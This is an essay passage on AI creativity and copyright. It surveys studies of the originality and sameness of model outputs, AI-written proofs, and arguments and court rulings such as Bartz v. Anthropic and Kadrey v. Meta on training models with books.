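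The human writers in this comparison were all successful, so it shows little about people in general. Their scores also varied a lot. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4 per cent higher than *Twilight*, a bigger gap than the one between poets and models.

GPT-4 had learned from newer and partly private text that the web collection lacked, which would have inflated its score. The researchers therefore compared its writing with text from three other models, and human novelists scored 30.3 per cent higher. This shows that GPT-4 wrote more like other models than novelists did, but it doesn't measure how far GPT-4 departed from human sources.

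The researchers also compared models before and after post-training on human ratings. This training lowered the index for novel writing by an average of 30.1 per cent when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9 per cent when close paraphrases counted too. In the table, the models' score after this training is set at 100, and the other scores are calculated from the published percentages. The table is a rough guide because the two comparisons used partly different models.

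| Novel writing | Models after training on ratings | Models before it | Professional writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 100 | about 143 | about 152 |
| Close paraphrases too | 100 | about 110 | about 203 |

Most of the gap in exact wording seems to come from post-training, since the versions of the models from before post-training scored nearly as high as the novelists. That fits the evidence that post-training makes prose bland. But post-training explains little of the gap when paraphrases also count as matches, so even the earlier versions were saying things that other people had said in different words.

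### A new phrase need not be a good one

The index doesn't measure whether a phrase makes sense in context. Shuffling the toy sentence into "moon the she apologised and door opened the" would probably raise its score to the maximum of 5, because nobody has written that before, even though it is nonsense. "The moon apologised" might be delightful in a fairy tale and absurd in a police report, but it would score the same in both.

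Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested how much this matters. They took 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write passages from summaries of the originals. Then 26 professional writers read the passages closely and rated individual phrases. A phrase counted as creative only if it made sense by itself, suited its context and struck the writers as original.

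The researchers measured how rare each phrase's wording was in the models' training data. Among the quarter of phrases with the rarest wording, about 91 per cent of ratings did not count the phrase as creative. That figure overstates the measure's weakness, because the writers found only about 7 per cent of all phrases original. Phrases with rare wording were more likely to be rated creative, but rarity was a poor guide to whether any particular phrase would be.

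Some phrases the writers admired used very common words. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional distance from his partner. In contrast, GPT-5 used very rare wording when it wrote that someone said the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", but a writer judged that the phrase didn't work in its context.

In the two open models' writing, phrases with rarer wording were less likely to suit their context. The researchers found no such pattern in the human passages. These models seem to have had trouble with Mednick's requirement that a new combination also be useful. They could find unusual combinations but were worse than *New Yorker* writers at telling which ones to keep.

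Saakyan and colleagues also tried two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds that a writer would find a phrase creative were about half as high for either model as for the *New Yorker* authors. But each model supplied only five passages, and most people would probably also do worse than those authors.

### One answer and many

The originality of a single answer differs from the variety among many answers, and language models do much better on the first. If a hundred people ask a model for an unusual use for a brick and it gives them all the same new idea, each person's idea is original compared with everything written before, but the group has only one idea.

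Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 102 people and a set of models three standard tests of creativity. In the first, participants listed creative uses for objects such as a fork. In the second, they were given a starting word and wrote a chain of up to twenty words, each the next to come to mind. In the third, they listed ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett used seven models, each from a different developer, so that near-copies of one model wouldn't distort the result.

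A program converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured the distances between them. Originality depended on the distances within one person's or model's response, for example between an object and its suggested uses. Variety was the average distance between the responses of different people, or of different models.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
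|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as the people, but their answers were far more alike. The models still varied less than the people (0.708 against 0.850) when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses for objects, so similar phrasing doesn't fully explain the difference. Telling the models to be as bold as possible and promising them $200 for the highest score raised their variety on the uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

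Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones may be even more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the uses test to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between models from different developers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest to below 0.40 among the latest. On a hundred ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers call their analysis preliminary. They collected one response to each prompt from each model, and haven't yet ruled out effects of response length.

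The requests came from a larger study that has attracted more attention, Jiang, Chai and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). In its main analysis, 25 models each answered a hundred requests fifty times. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers called time a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

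The study had no human comparison, so it can't show that people would have given more varied answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to one question will resemble each other because they are about the same thing. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7 for similarity. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. In one of the original tests, 61.2 per cent of pairs passed that mark, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores imply.

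However, a river did appear in 80.5 per cent of the 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. They note that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. To test this, they collected metaphors from people online, but they abandoned the comparison because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

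It is also unclear what to compare a single model with. A person writing fifty metaphors about time can remember the earlier ones and avoid repeating them. Jiang and colleagues collected each of a model's fifty answers separately, so the model couldn't do this. The repetition they found within one model is therefore weaker evidence of a difference from people than Wenger and Kenett's results across models.

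Better prompts help somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet with startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still converged on similar ones, many of them about digital technology.

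The recombination view roughly predicts this sameness. If new ideas come from recombining stored material, people or models with similar material should have similar ideas. Developers train their models on much of the same web and then post-train them in similar ways, whereas Wenger and Kenett's 102 people had read different books and lived different lives. On this account, sampling seven models is closer to sampling one writer seven times than to sampling seven writers. Researchers could test this by training models on very different collections of text and checking whether their answers became more varied.

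### Learning an author's style

A model can absorb an author's style without repeating any of the author's sentences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared how well models and trained writers imitate a style. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and asked them to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers had no time limit and received twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain.

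GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Readers saw a human excerpt and a model's excerpt without knowing which was which. They chose which was better written and, with the real author's passage beside them, which was closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

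In the second part of the study, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passages that the writers had been asked to emulate. The table shows how often readers chose the model's excerpt. The first two rows are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| Model's preparation | Readers | Chose the model for style | Chose the model for quality |
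|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and samples only | Trained writers | about 29% | about 27% |
| Instructions and samples only | General readers | about 51% | about 57% |
| Further training on the author's books | Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| Further training on the author's books | General readers | 80% | 70% |

The further training reversed the trained writers' preference. It also removed habits that had made the models' prose recognisable, such as a reliance on clichés. An AI detector identified 97 per cent of the earlier excerpts as machine-written but only 3 per cent of the later ones. So models can write in styles other than their usual one, and some of the sameness across models may come from a style that developers could train away.

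The researchers report that the excerpts did not repeat passages from the books. That check matters, because training a model on an author's books can also bring out text that it had memorised. If it is right, the model had learned how an author writes without simply copying what the author wrote. The number of books made little difference to the results, so a short career's worth of work was often enough. (By then, of course, the model had already learned English from a vast amount of other text.)

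The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because the specially trained models had learned from an author's complete works, while the writers had twenty samples and whatever they had read before. A writer who spent six months reading only Han Kang might do much better. The excerpts were also short, so the study doesn't show that a model could sustain the style for a whole novel.

More importantly, it tested imitation rather than originality. The instructions specified what should happen in each excerpt, so neither the writers nor the models had to think of it. A model did better on style the more it sounded like somebody else, whereas García Márquez tried not to sound like Faulkner.

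Success at absorbing a style also depends on the method. In *The Art That Poses Back* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT made new images in the style of twelve contemporary artists, working from single examples without further training. The artists gave the results an average of 3.58 out of 10 for recognisable style and 4.83 for artistic value. They knew that a machine had made the images and may have been especially critical of imitations of their own work. But their low marks resemble the trained writers' judgement of models that were given only samples.

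### Proofs that nobody had written

The claim that models can't go beyond their sources is easier to test in mathematics, where people agree on what counts as a solution. In December 2026 Anthropic published a Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades.

The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for moving every point of a space while keeping straight lines through the origin straight. An invariant subspace is a smaller part of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. Every linear operator on a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two) has one. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a Spanish blog post, explains that this is because there is always some line whose points the operator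 only stretches, shrinks or rotates within that line.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in a separable Hilbert space, a standard kind of space with infinitely many dimensions. They asked whether every bounded linear operator on such a space has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin alone and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the computer-readable version of the proof, and three separate proof checkers accepted it.

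A few days earlier, in November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed on his blog. This problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

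permanent = *ad* + *bc*

The formulas look almost the same, and for a grid this small they are equally easy to compute. As the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the cube of the grid's width. The proofs show that no polynomial number of these operations is enough for the permanent.

These results show that a model can produce something its sources don't contain. Nobody had solved either problem before, so the training data couldn't have included a solution.

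These results don't refute the recombination view. A formal proof starts from axioms and earlier theorems and applies accepted rules to them. The auditors found that Claude's whole proof rests on three standard axioms. In Hume's broad sense, such a proof is entirely recombination, and so is every formal proof by a human mathematician. Mathematicians had already found operators without invariant subspaces in Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces, so Claude may have had useful examples to build on. In Boden's terms, the proof is probably exploratory creativity, since Claude found something that the existing rules of mathematics allowed.

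The proofs show that recombination can lead to something important that nobody knew. So recombining old material doesn't by itself make a model's work unoriginal. But defenders of the learning analogy can't conclude from the proofs that Claude found its operator the way a mathematician would have, because a finished proof doesn't show how it was found.

The proofs also don't settle whether models can be original in art. A correct solution to a famous open problem is bound to be both new and valuable, but a piece of writing can be one without the other. The shuffled sentence about the moon is new but worthless, and a fine imitation of Han Kang may be worth reading without being very new.

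Developers can't reward a good story automatically, as they can a correct proof, because no program can verify that a story is good and readers often disagree. In the first part of the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, agreement about quality among the general readers was only 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement among the trained writers was 0.41.

Sameness also matters less in mathematics than in fiction. A theorem isn't worse when several models can prove it, and OpenAI's proof of VP ≠ VNP didn't make Anthropic's any less correct. But if every model asked to write about a man who wakes up transformed turned him into an insect, readers would soon tire of the idea, however good each story was.

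## Whether the likeness justifies training without permission

Even if a model and a novelist learned and wrote in the same way, people could still disagree about whether a company needs permission to train on a novel. Some think the likeness would make permission unnecessary, because nobody needs permission to be influenced. Others think the answer depends instead on factors such as who profits, who can take responsibility for the result, or what happens to the market for the older books.

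Two imaginary cases can test the arguments against training without permission. One is a human imitator, who reads everything García Márquez wrote and publishes a novel in his manner without copying a sentence. The other is a responsible company, which buys a copy of every book it trains on, leaves out authors who object, and stops its model from reciting what it has memorised. An argument against training is doubtful if it also applies to the imitator. If it doesn't apply to the responsible company, it is an argument about how companies train models rather than about training itself.

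### A right that would cover people too

A right against training would have to let creators refuse AI training without letting them forbid people to learn from their work. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, calls this the central challenge for such a right. The philosopher Eric Shoemaker argued in 2024 that copyright can't reasonably let creators refuse AI training while leaving people free to learn.

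Writing about image generators, Shoemaker imagines a digital artist, David Davidson, whose fans use one to make pictures in his style. Davidson complains that he will lose commissions, that the software profits from a style he spent years developing, and that he can no longer control what his style is used to promote.

Shoemaker sympathises with the first complaint but doesn't think copyright is the remedy. Power looms also put weavers out of work, and nobody thinks copyright should have protected them. Meeting the second complaint would take something more like a patent. Copyright stops people from copying a work, whereas a patent stops them from making, using or selling an invention at all, and is much harder to get. If artists could charge for every profitable use of their pictures, they would also need licences for whatever had inspired them, and struggling artists would probably pay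 out more than they received. The third complaint applies to human imitators too, since they can take away an artist's control over a style just as a program can.

One compromise is a right that applies only to AI. Shoemaker calls this ad hoc because its only purpose would be to protect artists from disruption, and other workers have just as good a claim to that protection.

The argument depends partly on a trained model containing no copies. Shoemaker compares training to walking around the Louvre and taking detailed notes on the heights, materials and curves of the sculptures. Nobody could rebuild a statue from such notes, but researchers rebuilt almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, so the comparison fails for heavily memorised works. Their authors can object to copying in the ordinary sense, without claiming a right to stop others from being influenced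 by their work.

For all the other works, Shoemaker's argument is harder to answer. But it assumes that creators can object only to someone learning from their work and profiting from it. Shoemaker's critics look for something else in training that ordinary influence lacks.

### Labour, consent and a fair share

In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze starts from John Locke's theory of property, which says that people own their labour and therefore what they make with it. One protesting artist compared AI companies to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat without paying. Baking bread from the wheat takes work too, but it doesn't give the baker a right to the wheat. But a human who imitates García Márquez also makes a novel out of his labour. Goetze recognises that the argument would therefore make most art theft, and looks for a difference between the two cases.

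One difference is consent. Artists who share their work expect other artists to learn from it, and generally think this is good. Until recently, most of them didn't know that companies were collecting it to train models. Goetze compares this with social networks that use people's personal news to target advertising. People shared the news with their friends but didn't agree to its use in advertising. On this view, an accepted custom allows the imitator to learn without asking, but a company has to ask first. Even the responsible company falls short, because it uses work unless the author objects.

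This does separate people from companies, but it relies on what creators expected when they shared their work, and expectations change. A novelist who publishes a book in 2026 knows that companies train models on novels. Knowing about a practice isn't the same as agreeing to it, but if so, custom can't be the only thing that makes human influence acceptable. The first scholar who counted a poet's words to study his style had no custom to rely on either, and hardly anyone would say that the scholar needed permission.

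Goetze also argues that the results are unfair. Locke held that people may take from what everyone shares only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Training doesn't use up a novel, so Goetze applies the idea to income and opportunity. Image generators take work from artists, many of them badly paid, and enrich large technology companies. A human artist borrows from a few works at a time and produces slowly, while a generator draws on its whole training set and produces very fast.

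This argument doesn't apply to the imitator, because one more novel in the style of García Márquez leaves plenty of room for others. It applies to the responsible company, because its model could put writers out of work even though the company bought their books. But it would apply equally to a company that trained only on authors who had died centuries ago, if its model was good enough. Goetze accepts that the unfairness would persist even if artists received royalties. The argument is therefore a good reason to tax AI companies or support artists, but a poor reason to give each author control over training. Shoemaker, who compares AI images to an invasive plant that crowds out native ones, recommends much more public money for the arts.

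### Freedom of thought and the ban on cameras

James McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), which Bozenhard summarises and criticises, offers two further arguments. In the first, McIntyre supposes that creators have strong, patent-like rights over their work. A reader's freedom of thought would usually outweigh those rights, so nobody could forbid a person to learn from a novel. A model has no moral status or freedom of thought, so nothing would outweigh the creator's rights against training.

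Freedom of thought protects an imitator who reads, but it isn't clear that it protects one who publishes, because selling a novel is more than thinking. Brauneis points out that the comparison is really between people who learn without computers and people who learn to automate the job. The engineers have a right to freedom of thought, though their model does not. It would be a stretch for them to say that copying millions of books is part of their own thinking, but a linguist who trains a small model to study Kafka's sentences might sincerely say so. In any case, McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such strong rights in the first place.

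He prefers his second argument. A gallery can let visitors look at its paintings and still ban cameras. Similarly, a website owner can admit human readers and block programs that collect text for training. The imitator can look for as long as they like, and a company that obeys the owner's notice has done nothing wrong. The argument also has the advantage of not relying on any claim about how models or people learn.

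Bozenhard objects that this right belongs to the owner of the website, who is often not the creator. McIntyre replies that creators can negotiate, but few of them are famous enough to have much influence over a gallery, let alone Instagram. Meta has trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. In many countries users have no practical way to refuse, and an illustrator who leaves Instagram in protest loses an audience.

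The gallery comparison fits books even less well, because a bookshop can't control what customers do at home the way a gallery controls what visitors do on its premises. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic bought millions of print books, many of them used, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

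### Answering for one's influences

Bozenhard's own proposal relies on what he calls inspirational responsibility. People can answer for what they do with other people's work, and models can't. Readers praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer in *Ulysses*, and blame plagiarists for taking credit for someone else's work. They can also ask a writer to explain a debt to another writer, or even why he read a particular book. Bozenhard thinks that creative life depends on this practice, because without it people would stop caring about originality and credit.

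This reflects well on the human imitator. Critics who call the novel derivative still treat its author as someone who can answer for it. George Harrison had to answer in court even for a tune he had borrowed unknowingly.

A stronger objection to Bozenhard's argument is that a company is responsible for the model. The model can't explain why it was trained on a certain novel, but the company's staff can, because they chose the data. Bozenhard anticipates this objection and says that so many people might share the responsibility that there would be too much of it to distribute. But sharing blame among many people doesn't leave nobody to blame. Hundreds of people work on a film, and a novelist whose plot they stole can still sue the studio.

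A model's lack of responsibility also doesn't imply that creators may forbid training. Cameras can't be held responsible for photographs either, but nobody bans them for that reason, because the photographer can be. Bozenhard would need to show that training makes it harder to hold people responsible for their influences. It may well, since a writer who takes a phrase from a model usually can't find out whose phrase it was. But the natural remedy for that is a duty to trace and credit sources rather than a right to forbid training. Bozenhard acknowledges that he hasn't yet worked out what property right would follow from his idea.

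### A right to charge for training

Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.’*, argue that the law could let people learn freely from copyrighted works without much harm because people learn slowly and produce little. No person could absorb thousands of artists' work and turn out variations on all of it. AI companies can, so Malone and Pasquale argue that creators should be able to charge them for training. Their argument doesn't depend on models lacking anything that people have.

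American copyright owners have six exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) sets out for lawyers a proposal to add a seventh, called a "learnright". Creators who wanted the protection would opt in, and brokers or a central body would negotiate fees for them, much as the American organisation ASCAP collects royalties for songwriters. Auditors would check what companies had trained on, and employees who reported violations could earn rewards.

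The learnright does not apply to human imitators, and it lets a company train on a work if the company pays. Shoemaker would call it ad hoc, but the objection is weaker here. Few people think it arbitrary to set a fishing quota for trawlers but not for anglers, and nobody has to prove that a net catches fish in a different way from a hook. A more serious worry is that the fees might be very small. If a company spent $1 billion on training data and divided the money among works by length, an 80,000-word novel would earn about $13 from a model trained on as much text as A.X K2, and about $3 from one trained on as much as LongCat-2.0.

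But companies value books more highly than most text. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) in *Kadrey v. Meta* reports that Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Divided among the nearly 200,000 titles in Books3, that would be about $500 a book. Meta found licensing harder than expected, partly because authors usually hold the relevant rights themselves and no organisation licenses them collectively. The body that Malone and Pasquale propose would help with this problem.

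### Two judges and one comparison

Without a learnright, American courts have to decide whether training is fair use. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work was used, and the effect on the work's market. The first factor favours a user whose purpose is "transformative", which roughly means doing something new with the work instead of replacing it.

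AI companies usually use the learning analogy as a defence, but the authors' side used it too in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. In *Bartz*, the authors argued that training Claude was like training a person to read and write. In *Kadrey*, law professors who supported the authors told the court that training a model on a book was like a person reading it. If that is right, a company that trains on a novel is using it for its ordinary purpose, which readers normally pay for.

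Judge Alsup accepted the comparison in *Bartz* but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that authors can't stop people from learning from their books, so they can't stop Anthropic either. People may have to pay to get a book, but he thought it "unthinkable" to charge them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He asked whether someone who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would violate copyright, and answered, "Of course not."

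The authors also argued that computers shouldn't be allowed to do everything people do. They cited an earlier decision against Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal research system to train its own tool. Alsup replied that Ross's tool found existing court opinions, just as the rival's did, whereas Claude writes new text. He called training "spectacularly" transformative. It is a little odd to call training transformative and also liken it so closely to reading, which is the ordinary use of a book. His answer seems to be that the transformation lies in what the reader or the model goes on to write.

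In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison twice, and the first rejection helped Meta. When he considered the purpose of training, he said a model learns statistical patterns by predicting words billions or trillions of times, which isn't how a person reads. He added that teaching a student benefits only that student, while anyone can use a model to help them write. He therefore concluded that training had a different purpose from reading and was highly transformative.

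The same difference counted against Meta the second time, when he was considering the market. If anyone can use a model to write, anyone can use it to produce countless books that compete with the authors' own. This is why he called Alsup's remark about schoolchildren "inapt". The two conclusions are consistent, because a tool that is useful to many people can still harm some. But they show that authors don't necessarily gain when a judge decides that models and people learn differently.

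| Point | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Competing works written with the model | not a harm that copyright law is concerned with | a harm that could decide a case, but the authors offered no evidence |
| Passages from the authors' books | no claim that any reached users | at most 50 words of any book |
| Downloading pirated books | not fair use when the company keeps them in a permanent library | transformative, because the purpose was training |
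| Training on the books | fair use | fair use on the evidence in this case |

The judge who favored the comparison with human readers was also the stricter of the two about piracy. These positions are consistent, because a student who steals books is still guilty of theft even if he learns from them.

### Harm to the market

Chhabria thought training without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, yet he ruled for Meta. The thirteen authors mainly argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that they had lost the chance to sell licences for training. He found the snippets too short to matter, which fits the evidence that Llama 3.1 70B kept very little of *Sandman Slim*. He also held that the authors weren't entitled to the market for training licences. Counting such lost fees would be circular, because a company owes them only if training isn't fair use.

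He believed the authors should have argued that AI would flood the market with similar books, which he called market dilution. He expected it to affect some writers more than others. Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known ones might not. Ordinary romances and spy novels were at risk, while memoirs were harder to predict because people read them for the person who wrote them. The authors had barely mentioned dilution, so the ruling applies only to them, and others can still make the argument.

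Groups that represent authors and publishers liked this part of the ruling. The Authors Guild welcomed the rejection of what it called a "flawed comparison" with teaching people. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* quotes Chhabria with approval and calls Alsup's version absurd because AI works so fast and can memorise so much. By contrast, Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) considers it equally plausible that AI will make human authors more capable, and says the evidence so far points that way.

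Neither prediction is certain. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that general readers preferred the prose of a model trained on an author's books, which gives Chhabria's worry some support, at least for short passages. The finding doesn't show that people would buy whole novels by a model.

The argument from dilution applies to the responsible company, whose model could write as many novels as any other model, but not to the human imitator, who can't flood a market alone. To win, however, authors must show that copying their books made the flood worse. One novelist will usually be unable to show this, because a model trained without that novel would write almost as well. Romance writers who sued as a group would have a better chance, since a model trained without any modern romances would probably write poor ones.

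This stems from a disagreement about what copyright is for. Alsup thinks it protects authors from people who copy their works, and that competition from new works is fair even when their writers learned from the old ones. Chhabria thinks its main purpose is to keep people writing. If he is right, large numbers of machine-written novels could matter even if the models had learned from books exactly as people do, because the novels could discourage writers just as much.

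Chhabria also pointed out that a company that loses a fair-use case doesn't normally have to give up the technology and can pay for a licence instead. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that such rulings would stop AI development, given how much money the companies expect to make from it.

### What human learners pay for

In a report released in May 2025, a few weeks before the two rulings, the US Copyright Office gave two reasons for doubting the learning analogy. The first was that learning doesn't excuse every kind of copying, even by people, so a student can't copy all the books in a library to educate himself. The second was that people retain only imperfect impressions of what they read, while AI training uses perfect copies and produces a model that can create at superhuman speed and scale.

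The second reason rests partly on a confusion between the text a model trains on and the text it keeps. A company's copies of its training books are perfect, but most models retain little of the wording of most books. The point about speed and scale is sounder, though it concerns what models produce more than how they learn. Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* accuses the Office of favouring rights holders. The Office's report doesn't bind the courts.

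Brauneis argues for the first reason in detail. If he photocopied a library's copy of a Rachel Louise Snyder novel from cover to cover so that he could study it, he would infringe her copyright, even if he swore truthfully that he would never write anything similar. (Snyder is among the authors suing both OpenAI and Meta.) Schools and universities have more freedom to copy, within limits. When academic publishers sued Georgia State University for giving students 48 excerpts from books, the court eventually found 37 fair and 11 unfair. It allowed a chapter that made up 6.25 per cent of one book but not an excerpt of 1.58 per cent from another, largely because the second book's publisher could show that people paid to license excerpts.

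Brauneis also answers a defender of AI companies who wrote that journalists at *The New York Times* never paid Ernest Hemingway's estate for learning to write short, sharp sentences. He thinks this is almost certainly false, because some of those journalists must have bought a Hemingway novel, and part of the price went to the estate. American households own an average of 114 books, most of which they bought.

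Atkinson argues in *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* that if companies may download almost any work because their models learn from it, then people, who certainly learn from books, may do the same. Few defenders of copyright or of AI companies would welcome this conclusion. Alsup avoids it by refusing to excuse Anthropic's library of more than seven million pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the authors' claims.

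So the analogy, applied consistently, doesn't let a company take books for free, but it doesn't give authors much either. A student who has bought a novel can learn from it for life without asking anyone, and if the copy is second-hand, as Brauneis's copy of Snyder's novel was, the author earns nothing from the sale. A company treated the same way would owe authors at most the price of a copy, which the responsible company already pays.

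Brauneis thinks companies should owe more than human readers do, because people's freedom to read depends on their limitations. Copyright gives authors control over copying and very little control over reading. This works for people, who can read a book without copying it and can read only so many. A computer has to copy a book to process it, and it can process millions.

Brauneis adds that computers can't enjoy books or act on that enjoyment, which makes their processing fundamentally different from reading. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that the law should ignore that difference, which he makes in reply to scholars who say training should be fair use because a computer feels nothing when it processes a novel. His case would be stronger if it relied on scale alone.

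### Whether the weights are a copy

Alsup's ruling describes four kinds of copy that Anthropic made of each book it chose for training. Engineers made the first three when they copied the book from the company's library, removed things like page numbers, and converted the text into tokens. The fourth, according to the authors, was a compressed copy inside the trained model. Alsup assumed that they were right, and even that the model could have reproduced the books almost word for word. He still found the training to be fair use, because the company's filters kept any such text from users.

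American law defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine's help if necessary. A disk that holds a model's weights seems to fit this definition, since it is a material object and researchers have used such weights to reproduce whole books. But an ordinary file of *1984* gives the same text every time, while a model may produce a given passage on one try in two or one try in a thousand. The phrase probabilistic "copies" in Lemley and Cooper's title is therefore apt. The definition doesn't specify how probable a passage must be before the weights contain a copy of it.

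European courts have disagreed about this. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled on a claim by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that storing them in the weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining didn't apply, because it allows copying for analysis and the models had kept the lyrics themselves. OpenAI had argued that its models store only what they have learned from the training data as a whole.

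A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs it had trained on, because its weights didn't store them. The two courts considered different laws, models and evidence, so both could be right about the facts. A model can memorise a popular song but keep nothing recognisable of an ordinary photograph.

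García Márquez said that he could recite the whole of *Pedro Páramo*, and nobody would say that he infringed Rulfo's copyright by knowing it. Even if he and a model had both memorised the novel perfectly, the law might treat only the model as a copy. This would be sensible because anyone can download the weights of an open model, which is impossible with a person's memory. If those weights are a copy of *Harry Potter*, a company that publishes them is also distributing the book.

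For closed models, one question is whether users see copied text. A federal court in New York is hearing a group of lawsuits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft, and had not ruled on fair use as of November 2026. OpenAI maintains that training on publicly available internet material is fair use. *The New York Times* says that GPT-4 has memorised its articles, and attached a hundred alleged examples to its complaint. Alsup did not have to consider such a claim in *Bartz*, but he wrote that the authors there "would have a different case" if users had seen infringing text.
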